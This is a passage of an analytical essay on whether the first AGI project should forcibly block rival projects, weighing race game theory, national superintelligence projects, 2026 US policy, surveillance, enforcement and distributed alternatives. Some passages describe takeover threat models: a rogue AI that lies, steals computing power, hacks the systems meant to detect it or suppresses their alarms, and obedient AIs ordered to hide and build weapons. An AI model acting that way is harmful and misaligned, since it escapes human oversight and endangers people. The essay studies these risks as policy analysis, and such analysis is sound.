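In 2022, Andrew Critch published an objection that applies even if the company never carries out its plan. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first success, one of them will probably build an unsafe AI. But he denies that the first project should therefore plan to shut the others down by force, which he takes to include hacking, sabotage by tiny robots, mass media campaigns against competitors, and threats.

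He first argues that the project must hire people who accept, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Such people will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will become less willing to help them. As the team grows, its members will no longer all know one another, and they will begin to suspect colleagues who sound like outsiders. If the team gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. They would then be deciding whether to trust the AI when they least wanted to be told to wait.

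The plan also affects competitors, who learn from departing employees that the project is willing to destroy their property. They may also fear for their own safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people. Critch expects them to become more desperate, take more risks and spend less effort on safety. They would also see the race as winner-take-all.

Critch thinks humanity should have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet. But he objects to AI developers preparing to use them, and would rather they helped outsiders regulate the technology.

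His evidence is limited. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured such a plan, but he noted that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share it. Nobody has documented a company that adopted the plan and then suffered these effects, so the argument rests on how people usually respond to threats. It is easier to accept that they would respond badly than to judge how much danger this would add.

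### A race between two projects

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how fear of being blocked could make developers less careful. Two equally capable projects each choose to work carefully or hastily. The project that finishes first has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it worked carefully and a 30 per cent chance if it worked hastily. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first. Otherwise, the hasty one finishes first 90 per cent of the time.

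Each project values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other's safe win at *r*. If both are careful, a project has a 45 per cent chance of winning safely and a 45 per cent chance that the other does, so its expected payoff is 0.45 + 0.45*r*. The same method gives the other payoffs.

| This project's choice | Payoff if the other is careful | Payoff if the other is hasty |
|---|---|---|
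| Careful | 0.45 + 0.45*r* | 0.09 + 0.63*r* |
| Hasty | 0.63 + 0.09*r* | 0.35 + 0.35*r* |

A project does better by rushing when *r* is below 0.5 if the other project is careful, and when *r* is below about 0.93 if the other is rushing. Between those values, a project does best to copy what it expects the other to do.

Now suppose that losing to a rival who lets everyone continue is worth 0.8, and losing to one who blocks everyone else is worth 0.2. If a project thinks there is a chance *t* that its rival would block it, the expected value of losing is *r* = 0.8 − 0.6*t*. When *t* is zero, the project should be careful if it sees at least a 25 per cent chance that its rival is being careful too. When *t* is one third, that chance must be at least 72 per cent. Once *t* passes one half, the project does better by rushing, whatever its rival does.

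If both are certain that the winner will block the loser, both will be hasty, even if neither is reckless or malicious, and the risk of disaster will be 30 per cent instead of 10. Each gets a payoff of 0.42, but would have got 0.54 if both had been careful.

This version stops when the first project finishes. Without a block, the loser would carry on and might cause a disaster. If both projects finish, and both AIs have to be safe for anyone to benefit, a project that rushes endangers itself even when it loses. The two thresholds fall to about 0.47 and 0.57, so at *r* = 0.8 a project should be careful whatever the other does. If projects expect the loser to be blocked, they no longer have this reason for care, because the loser's AI would never run.

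But letting everyone finish is also dangerous. If two careful projects each carry an independent 10 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent. That chance rises to 27 per cent with three projects and 34 per cent with four. The risk with four is higher than that of a hasty race followed by a successful block. So even if Critch is right about how rivals would react, a block can still be the safer choice if it is reliable and many projects would otherwise follow, each about as dangerous as the last.

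*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a more general race. Each of *n* teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its AI works safely with probability *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The value 1 − *e* is the same as *r* in the smaller game.

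When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that formula gives 1 or more. When *μ* is 1, a team can gain as much by abandoning every precaution as by having the greatest skill instead of the least. In that case, two teams will both choose complete safety if their enmity, *e*, is 0.5. If *e* is 1, meaning that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the risk is 60 per cent when *e* is 0.5 and 80 per cent when *e* is 1.

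If teams expect the winner to block the rest, *e* increases during the race. The block itself also reduces the number of projects, but only after somebody has won, which is too late to make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues would rather reduce both *e* and the number of projects by building trust and merging teams.

They also found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, whether each team learns only its own skill or everybody's skill is public. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader with a close rival also takes more risks. A project might therefore make the race less dangerous by hiding how good its AI is, as long as its competitors did not suspect it of hiding a plan to block them.

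### Two replies to Critch

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepts that intending to block other projects causes problems, but says Critch listed those problems without comparing the plan to joint action by governments. For Wentworth, the question is which of the two aims lowers the risk of extinction more. He has little faith in governments, which have not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, though its risks are much easier to understand than those of AI and it involves far less money. He thinks aiming for a block by one project makes success "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely, even after allowing for how others would react.

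Wentworth is right that someone has to make the comparison, but his estimate of two orders of magnitude is extreme. It implies that joint action has at most a 1 per cent chance of success, even if a single project is certain to succeed. If premises 2 to 6 each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of one another, a single project would succeed about 33 per cent of the time and joint action about 0.3 per cent. One failure to ban a kind of virus research is weak evidence for a number that small. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the years of intention that would have to come before it.

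Scott Alexander offered a compromise. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act might be a bad idea, but thought that a well-meaning team that happens to have an AI capable of stopping all the others should perhaps use it. By then the team would have learned that other projects were probably close behind and that regulation had failed to prevent even its own AI. Alexander did not think this norm would speed up the race, since people who want power will take it regardless, and well-meaning teams should be equally happy whichever of them wins.

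This avoids some of what Critch fears, because a company with no such plan can hire ordinary researchers and cooperate with its neighbours. But a rival in the game responds to *t*, the chance that the winner would block it, regardless of when the winner decided to do so. If everyone knew of the norm, *t* would rise for every project that called itself well-meaning, and its rivals might not accept that description.

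An unplanned block would also be harder to carry out. A team with a lead like those of 2026 could use little except software, because it would still have all the design and construction to do.

Alexander worried that a team might act without being sure its AI was aligned. He thought this was an ordinary cost-benefit question, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased. One reason is that the most confident team moves first. Suppose five teams each get an AI that could act, all five are unsafe, and each team has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its AI is safe. The chance that at least one team acts is then 41 per cent.

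### National projects

A government does not have to fear arrest, and some people who expect superintelligence soon think a government should lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in 2024. He believes a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. He thinks such a lead would be decisive even against nuclear weapons, because AI could find submarines and mobile launchers and produce enough interceptors to stop the remaining missiles.

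His plan is for the United States and its democratic allies to get about two years ahead. They could use some of that time for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Once China and others saw that they were going to lose, the United States would offer not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up building their own. He compares this to the arrangement under which countries got help with nuclear power in return for not making bombs, with American military strength behind it.

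Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty before that point because, if a few months' lead can decide everything, any signatory could cheat and win. His own deal is hard to reach for the same reason, since a rival that expects to lose everything may attack first. The plan also needs two years, while the American lead over China in 2026 is about half a year. Aschenbrenner writes that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

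In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) described what a national project would involve, after a year of interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They come closer than Aschenbrenner to proposing a block. A key objective of the project they describe is to develop "AI-powered denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilise its position against its rivals. They blacked out the description of these capabilities before publication, so outsiders cannot tell whether the aim is a temporary delay or a permanent block.

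They would start by delaying China's progress, because they do not think faster American research would be enough to keep a lead. They would also secure the American laboratories against theft, and only then push towards a superintelligence. They want the project to build the narrowest tools that give a lasting advantage first, and to leave a broad superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. They also want much better intelligence on Chinese progress, which might give the United States the option of not building a superintelligence at all if nobody seemed likely to be able to control it. They add that a denial capability is useless if it behaves unpredictably, which is the same point as premise 4.

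They think the Department of Energy would probably have to own the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. But most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run AI research day to day. Companies would run the research, and the government would supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Companies would also have to pay for much of the project. The largest data-centre operators expected to spend about $300 billion in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal spending that Congress approves each year.

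Harris and Harris report that everyone they asked agreed a domestic project would use too much energy to hide. Existing data centres are too insecure, and early research suggests that nobody can secure them well enough, so the project would need a new one. Harris and Harris expect China to speed up its own work and sabotage the American project as soon as it finds out. A government project would therefore have legal authority and armed protection, but not the secrecy that a company might keep for a few months.

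Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they clearly favour a strong American effort. They also argue that China would do much the same if private companies continued without a national project. That is plausible for espionage, but a declared programme to deny China advanced AI would give it a much stronger reason for sabotage than a company selling chatbots does.

### Power at home

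A government that can block every foreign project could also overpower its own citizens. An AI that can break into a foreign army's computers can also break into those of a domestic court or an opposition party. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with superintelligence could build robotic police and soldiers that never disobey, and so end the risk of coups and popular revolts. He is writing about China, but the mechanism would work in any country. Even elected leaders depend on officials, soldiers and taxpayers who can refuse to cooperate, and these leaders would need them less if machines did the work.

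Harris and Harris see this danger in their own proposal. They write that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. The controlling group would have to be small for security, and automated research might shrink it to one person. A company would pose the same problem, with no elections or constitution to restrain it. After a successful block, there might be no other state strong enough to push back, which was Bostrom's worry about a bad singleton.

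They suggest borrowing from the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve any major decision, with codes and keys to prove that an instruction was genuine. Designers would settle in advance which decisions operators could take alone and which needed an elected official. The overseers would talk directly to researchers instead of relying on managers, and researchers would have legal protection and a duty to report problems. If an AI became persuasive enough, nobody could consult it alone. The project would need overseers who could halt the work and a way to remove people who seemed compromised.

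Suppose each of three officials has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse of power, and all three must agree. If they judge independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.1 per cent. If one leader appoints all three and can replace anyone who objects, it may stay close to 10 per cent. It may also stay that high if all three rely on advice from the AI they are supposed to control.

The nuclear comparison also has limits, some of which Harris and Harris point out. A missile crew has very few choices, mainly where to aim and whether to launch, while an AI can carry out almost any instruction someone can write down. A president cannot use a warhead to win an election or find out who is organising a protest. Harris and Harris admit that nobody has experience designing oversight for such a project, and that its members would have to set up the safeguards before they needed them. That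 takes time, and members of a project with a short lead would be tempted to put it off.

Some people in the industry would solve the problem by giving power to the AIs themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed this idea, "handoverism", in *Being Against Handoverism* (December 2026). Several people at the leading companies reject it, but he thinks they have no better plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, a project that blocked its rivals would still have to decide who or what should control the only remaining superintelligence.

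### American policy in late 2026

The United States has not announced a project to build a superintelligence and use it against other projects. Its policy towards AI companies relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026), commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector". Newsday (2026) reports that under this order officials can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developers agree. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), companies do not have to share information about their latest models. A company planning to block other projects would have no reason to release its best model, so even a compulsory review before release would miss it.

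Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, leading developers agreed at the White House in September to place outside evaluators inside their laboratories. Evaluators working there every day might notice a secret team or a large diversion of computing power. But this agreement is also voluntary, and a company could try to keep the evaluators away from the relevant staff.

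In October, President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the defence secretary as a member. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force has 120 days to recommend the federal government's role in regulation. At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter also covers whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force had no lasting strategy approved by Congress.

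The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. It is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). These bodies bring the intelligence services, the Pentagon and prosecutors into contact with the companies, so the government could probably respond quickly once it knew what a company had done, but it is less likely to find out in advance. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, wants the government to get regular reports on how much of their own research the companies have automated. Officials could learn from such reports that one company was about to pull ahead.

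The closest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which an earlier executive order created to speed up scientific discovery. New India Abroad's *Trump launches ‘genesis mission’ to drive AI-led US innovation* describes it as bringing together national laboratories, companies, universities and national security facilities, so it already has some of the partners that Harris and Harris want. But its purpose is science, and it is small. Townhall puts the developers' commitments at $2.4 billion worth of computing, less than 1 per cent of what the largest data-centre operators expected to spend in 2025.

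Others want the government to take over the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not control. In a second article, he insisted that he meant confiscation, not a bailout. Nationalising the American companies might lengthen the lead to half a year, but it would also put the whole industry under one president. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If Congress did that, no American company could lawfully build the AI that a block requires.

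## Keeping the block in place

Premise 6 is that the first project can keep the block in place long enough. Even if the project got past every rival and its own government and destroyed all the world's AI chips in a single night, people would still know how to make more.

### Rebuilding and evasion

A single strike would only delay the other projects, by months if the chip factories survived and probably by several years if their owners had to rebuild them.

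In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses a thought experiment to show how hard it is to get rid of knowledge. He imagines that anyone could make an atomic bomb from a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery. The American government bans nuclear physics to protect the secret. The physicists who lose their jobs try to guess what it is, some of them work it out, and eventually someone publishes it. Scientists abroad discover it independently. Even if the bombs brought down civilisation, the survivors would remember the method or later generations would find it again.

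AI chips are far harder to make than glass, so the first project could at least watch for large factories. It would have more trouble suppressing expertise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to advanced AI research. If there are 20,000 such people and one in a thousand would join a secret programme, a government could still recruit a team of twenty.

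That team could also use hardware the block doesn't recognise. In the earlier illustration, the world had 20 million AI chips and 20 billion other processors. If an ordinary processor does a five-hundredth of an AI chip's work, then one in a thousand of them, or 20 million, would equal 40,000 AI chips. The team would get much less than that in practice, because ordinary processors are hard to connect at high speed, but it might not need the full amount.

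The amount of compute needed also falls as algorithms improve. If it falls threefold a year, the slowest of the earlier estimates, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need about 1.7×10^21 in ten years, which one H100 could perform in seven weeks. If the block halved the pace of improvement, a thousand H100s could train the model in twelve days at the end of those ten years. Nobody knows whether algorithms can keep improving for that long, but if they do, a block that starts with data centres will eventually have to cover ordinary computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) expresses the hope that governments could leave consumer computers unmonitored, unless advanced models had already spread or dangerous AI needed very little compute.

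### How complete the block has to be

A block with a few gaps might be good enough if well-behaved AIs could contain a dangerous one that slipped through. Byrnes doubts they could, for the reasons given under premise 1. A dangerous AI could choose one weak point to attack, such as a city's water supply. It could also lie, steal computing power or start a pandemic while the well-behaved AIs waited for permission to respond.

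The law may add to the delay. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the owners of a defensive AI would be liable for what it did, so they might have to forbid it from hacking the computers running a dangerous AI. If they let it break the law, the public might react so strongly that the AI would have to take over the world to carry on.

Defenders also have to succeed every time. If they have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attack and face ten attacks a year, they have only about a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all over a decade.

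That figure is for independent attacks, but defenders would learn from each one. A dangerous AI trained on a small hidden cluster would also start with few resources. Its opponents might have thousands of times as much compute, and people would have good reason to refuse to deal with an AI that nobody had checked. These advantages would help a great deal against hacking or fraud, but less against an engineered disease that was already spreading.

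Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, disagrees with Byrnes in a different way. In his 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he expects that developers will mostly succeed in making AIs follow instructions and that the first people who control them will avoid apocalyptic attacks. But he fears that as more people get obedient AIs, someone could order one to hide, improve itself and build weapons until it could win. The most ruthless person would probably do so first. Herd thinks a handful of governments with such AIs could coexist for a while, as nine nuclear powers have, but not indefinitely.

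One reader replied that if the first attacker can win and stay dominant, a well-meaning project must also be able to block everyone else. Herd agreed that the same abilities would allow both, but he worried that decent people would hesitate until a block required far more bloodshed.

Byrnes doubts that anyone will carry out the extreme measures he considers. Responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous. His argument gives a reason to want a block, but it also means that one missed project could defeat the block.

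### Permanent machinery or a world government

Some critics conclude that a lasting block would require either machinery that keeps destroying forbidden hardware whether or not anyone consents, or something close to a world government, with the authority to inspect every country, decide what counts as a violation and punish violators.

Machinery with a fixed list of targets would be easier to check, but engineers could design around the list. Letting the machinery revise its own list would make it harder to evade, but people would then have to trust an AI to decide what they may build.

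The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted something like the second kind of machinery. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) suggested that an AI guardian might be humanity's best path to a superintelligence that shared human values. The guardian would be somewhat more intelligent than people and have access to a worldwide surveillance network. According to the summary in *Nanny AI*, it would prevent any technology that could hinder it, reinterpret its goals when humans asked, and hand over control to another AI at a set time. A later Goertzel paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a guardian that would prevent superintelligence forever.

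Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making such a guardian safe would mean solving most of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. If so, the project would gain little from starting with the guardian. The guardian would also have to work for a long time. In *Does humanity need an AI nanny*, an online discussion of the proposal, one reader considered a handover after 200 years. A guardian with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting that long. To have a 90 per cent chance, its yearly risk of failure would have to be about one in 1,900.

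The same reader noticed a contradiction. People would have to do research and build prototypes to prepare the better AI that eventually takes over, but that AI would itself be a threatening technology, so the guardian would have to prevent this work.

The first project might avoid the need for force by using its AI to persuade people that nobody should build another superintelligence. How well this works depends on how many people have to agree. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people today. If any one of them could use a destructive technology alone, he guesses that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

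Building advanced AI still takes a large organisation and thousands of chips, so the project could achieve a lot by persuading a few governments and companies. But governments change their minds, as the United States did repeatedly over chip exports to China. If the AI has to keep persuading people for decades, the campaign becomes another system that must run permanently, and the people it influences may not have agreed freely. Agreement based on evidence they could check for themselves would probably last longer.

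Superintelligence wouldn't remove the need for political support either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company solves alignment and assigns a superhuman AI to monitor the world. The AI comes up with far better methods than human researchers had, but putting them into practice still takes time, trust and political agreement.

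### Watching the world

Bostrom has described the most intensive form such monitoring might take. His paper is about technologies that would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people changed how they govern themselves. He argues that, at present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a disaster, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake.

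To illustrate the first remedy, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. When it detects something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches and listens, and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, states could watch everyone for less than 1 per cent of world economic output. Encryption would not protect anyone, because the cameras would see what people typed.

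A block on AI could start with much less monitoring than in Bostrom's imagined system. Inspectors would watch chip factories, data centres and perhaps the computers of AI researchers. If there are 20,000 such researchers, they are about one in 400,000 people worldwide. But if better algorithms made it possible to build a superintelligence on a few ordinary computers, the monitoring would have to cover more people and places, making it more like Bostrom's system.

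Inspectors may find a violation but be unable to stop it. The draft treaty acknowledges that its methods for detecting secret projects would not prevent a state from breaking the agreement openly. Somebody would have to threaten or use force against a state that expelled the inspectors and started building. Bostrom's second remedy, strong global governance, would provide the power to do that. He adds that one superpower could in theory provide it instead, if it became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, which is roughly what the first project would be trying to do.

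Bostrom does not claim that this would be good on balance. Despots could use the same surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to punish people who lived differently. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, it might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Bostrom says little about these dangers because he considers them well known. In a blog post called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should also look for unfamiliar harms.

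Other critics have attacked the proposal as if it were meant to solve every problem. When one reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objected that Bostrom had claimed no such thing, the essay's author agreed that Bostrom was giving one reason for surveillance, to weigh against others.

Bostrom also thinks such a surveillance system would take many years to build, whereas a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond. He considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but even an unused system would be hard to dismantle and could fall into the wrong hands. A first project with a lead of a few months would face the same shortage of time, because it would need its monitoring in place soon after the first strike, before anyone could assemble a hidden cluster from the remaining hardware.

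### What the time would be for

The project's task is easier if the block only has to last until people can build a safe superintelligence. Herd hopes that the first people to control a superhuman AI will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits of their AI broadly. Meanwhile, their AI would help them work out how to build a sovereign AI, one that acts on good values of its own instead of taking orders. They would launch it before a ruthless person could take control of their existing AI.

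Some of his readers disliked the last step because nobody could undo it. One wanted humans to keep the power to reverse whatever they did, because people disagree about which values are right and even good plans have unforeseen effects, such as the Industrial Revolution's effect on the climate. If the block is meant to end with a sovereign AI, the people in charge have to get its values right the first time.

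They would also have to decide when they were ready. The draft treaty suggests lifting restrictions when alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, experts agree that their methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. It also suggests having a globally monitored AI project by then. The Statement on Superintelligence, which some 68,000 people had signed by late 2025 according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), asks for a ban until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable. A 2024 proposal would use a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades.

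These conditions are sensible, but somebody has to judge whether the world has met them. A first project that blocks everyone else would be judging whether its own block should end. It would decide which scientists counted towards the consensus and would employ most of the people who could still do experiments. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that researchers have given little attention to how restrictions should end. A simple method is to cap the compute anyone may use for training and raise the cap when a stated condition is met. This lets people see the effects of a small relaxation before allowing a larger one. It is safe only if a mistake at one level would not be fatal.

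A project that has met premises 2 to 5 seems much more likely to hold a block for a few years than for several decades. It could watch the largest sites and the best-known researchers while others rebuilt. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so a few years may or may not be enough.

### Pressure from inside the project

The people who control the block may not use all the time it gives them. *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, a 2024 essay, calls the reason "internal time pressure". Its scenario starts from very favourable assumptions. A group has been increasing its own intelligence in stages, giving each new enhancement to only a quarter of its members as a precaution. The group builds a limited AI that uploads its members, permanently removes any threat from rival projects and keeps everyone calm and sane. The AI also ensures that any sovereign AI they launch will pursue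 exactly the goal they give it. The members can launch a sovereign AI by majority vote, and can also vote to take away a member's say. They already have a popular proposal for the sovereign AI's goal and intend to spend a long time checking it.

The members with the newest enhancement then realise that it has changed their values. The others could discover this at any moment and exclude them. If they wait, they may lose their influence over the sovereign AI, including over how it settles disagreements between people. Launching now would preserve that influence, but they would risk launching with a flaw in the proposal that nobody has found.

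They make up a quarter of the group, so they need to win over just over a third of the others. They are also its most capable members, and their enhancement may have made them more persuasive. They could honestly argue that waiting is dangerous, because a later enhancement might produce people who hide strange values.

A group that succeeds in building the limited AI might still miss a flaw in the goal. The essay compares this to putting a man on the moon, which takes different skills from predicting how the project will affect society. It also describes a flaw in one version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This version, based on a parliament, would have given extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. The proposal was fairly prominent, but the flaw went unnoticed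 for years.

Some invented numbers show when a faction would take the risk. Suppose it values a successful launch of its own proposal at 1 and a failed one at 0, and sees a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw. Launching now is worth 0.8. If it waits, the group will find and fix any flaw, but the faction has only a 30 per cent chance of keeping control, and it values the others' choice at 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65, so the faction launches. If it values the others' choice at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.93 and it waits. It also waits if it values the others' choice at 0.5 but thinks a flaw could be as bad as success is good. Failure is then valued at −1, so launching is worth 0.6, which is less than 0.65.

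In the essay's second scenario, a large population of ordinary people controls the limited AI, with no enhanced minds or secrets involved. Launching a sovereign AI takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One group has enough support to launch an AI with its favourite goal, but it can see that a minority with different values is growing every year. If the group has 70 per cent of the vote and loses one percentage point a year, it can win a referendum for only a little over three years. It might therefore launch within that time, leaving alignment researchers about three years even though the block could have lasted for centuries.

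The argument may apply to any group that can launch an AI, expects to lose that ability, and thinks its present design is probably good enough. A president near the end of a term could be in this position, and so could a company that expects to be nationalised. A legitimate process doesn't remove the pressure. In another example, the United Nations Security Council authorises the block and a worldwide electorate chooses the next AI's goal, but people still have to choose in a hurry.

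The essay does not estimate how likely any of this is, and it acknowledges that the members with changed values might confess and accept the result. It sets out to show, and does show, that at least one plausible path leads from a perfect block to a rushed launch, and that people should therefore study proposed goals now. For premise 6, this means the time available for research may be much shorter than the life of the block.

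### Preventing permanent mistakes

The people in charge could also keep the block far too long. If they forbid a harmless kind of research by mistake, no one else may be able to do the work that would show their error. If they fill the world's institutions with people who share their values, later generations may never have a real chance to choose differently. A guardian like Goertzel's, ordered to prevent anything that could hinder it, might stop people from developing the means to correct it.

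An end date would help only if the people in charge could not cancel it. The enforcing AI could shut down unless a vote renewed the block every five years. But rivals would then know when to be ready, and if alignment was still unsolved by that date, the race would resume anyway. A faction that expected to lose the next vote would also have another reason to launch early.

Shared keys could make a hasty launch harder. Finke describes proposals in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. If the first project accepted this arrangement for its own data centres, no faction inside it could launch a new AI without the cooperation of the other key holders. It would be difficult to decide how many of them must agree.

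Suppose there are five key holders, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of approving a safe AI and a 10 per cent chance of approving an unsafe one. If all five must agree, the chance of approval is one in 100,000 for an unsafe AI, but only 33 per cent for a safe one. If three are enough, the chances are about 0.9 per cent for an unsafe AI and 94 per cent for a safe one. A majority rule therefore works well, but, like approval by several officials inside a national project, only if the holders judge independently. They might not if most of them depended on the first project for protection.

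Outside inspectors could report that the project was breaking its own rules, but after a successful block there might be nobody strong enough to act on the report. The inspectors or key holders would therefore need the power to stop enforcement themselves, but a hostile government could use that power to restart its own AI programme.

Other states would be most likely to get such safeguards before the block begins, while they can still threaten the project. The project would have a reason to agree, because a state that held a key would lose less from the block and have less cause to attack. But the project would have to reveal its plan and let other governments help decide how to carry it out.

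## Prevention by many actors instead of one

Premise 7 is that no less dangerous route can achieve what a block would. People who accept the danger but reject the block have suggested several alternatives. States and companies could share the work of prevention, well-behaved AIs could gradually reduce the risk, or governments could agree to stop development or pursue it jointly.

### Pivotal processes

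Critch objects to companies that plan a pivotal act, but he still wants the world to change course. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he separates the outcome from the way people reach it. He calls it a pivotal act when one company, person or AI brings about the change alone, and a pivotal process when many states and companies each contribute a part.

His example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure. A network of emitters can also shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI, using an electromagnetic pulse produced without a nuclear explosion. An institution that imposed this on everyone would be carrying out a pivotal act. In the distributed version, companies might design and build the emitters, and each government would install them on its own territory.

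Critch thinks prevention by many actors is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier, since nobody has to fear that one laboratory is about to remake the world, and no laboratory has to hire people willing to do so. He admits it would take a lot of difficult coordination, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounds mild only because it is vague, and that the emitters would need someone to monitor every computer in the world. He asked what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused, whether drones would kill leaders who resisted, and who would control the drones. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

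The example also has technical problems. One reader thought that a non-nuclear emitter would in practice be an explosive weapon, so a false alarm would amount to a missile strike, possibly on China or Russia. If the system watched 10,000 data centres and had a one-in-a-million chance per day of wrongly flagging each of them, it would attack three or four a year by mistake. Another reader argued that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complex, so an AI with superhuman hacking skills could probably break into it. The AI could then suppress the alarm while it disabled the emitters or moved to shielded computers.

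Critch had asked readers to assume that the system would work because he was writing about how to reach an outcome, not which outcome to choose. Yudkowsky's questions are also less damaging when each government acts at home. A state can close a dangerous data centre on its own territory with powers it already has, without a world dictatorship. Coercion between states begins only when some refuse. But until every state joins, a careless project can move to one that hasn't.

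### Reducing the risk step by step

Christiano doubts that any single act has to be decisive. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he names three ways aligned AIs could reduce the danger. They could advance alignment research, help demonstrate convincingly what an unaligned AI might do, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Plausible examples of free energy are badly protected computers and profitable work that nobody has yet automated. If trustworthy AIs have already secured the computers and taken the work, a hostile AI that appears later has less to exploit.

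In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky objects that one careless latecomer could still destroy the world. Suppose, for illustration, that gradual measures cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but no lower, because some developers ignore every precaution. The total risk over twenty years would fall from 64 to 18 per cent, but over a century it would still be 63 per cent.

Gradual measures answer the objection only if they also affect developers who don't want them. Alignment research helps only developers who use it, and demonstrations help only if somebody has the power to act on them. Using up free energy is the most promising of the three because it weakens a hostile AI whoever built it, but it would do little against an AI that could design a lethal pathogen. Christiano's approach provides more time, possibly a lot of it, but it probably has to end in rules that bind careless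 developers.

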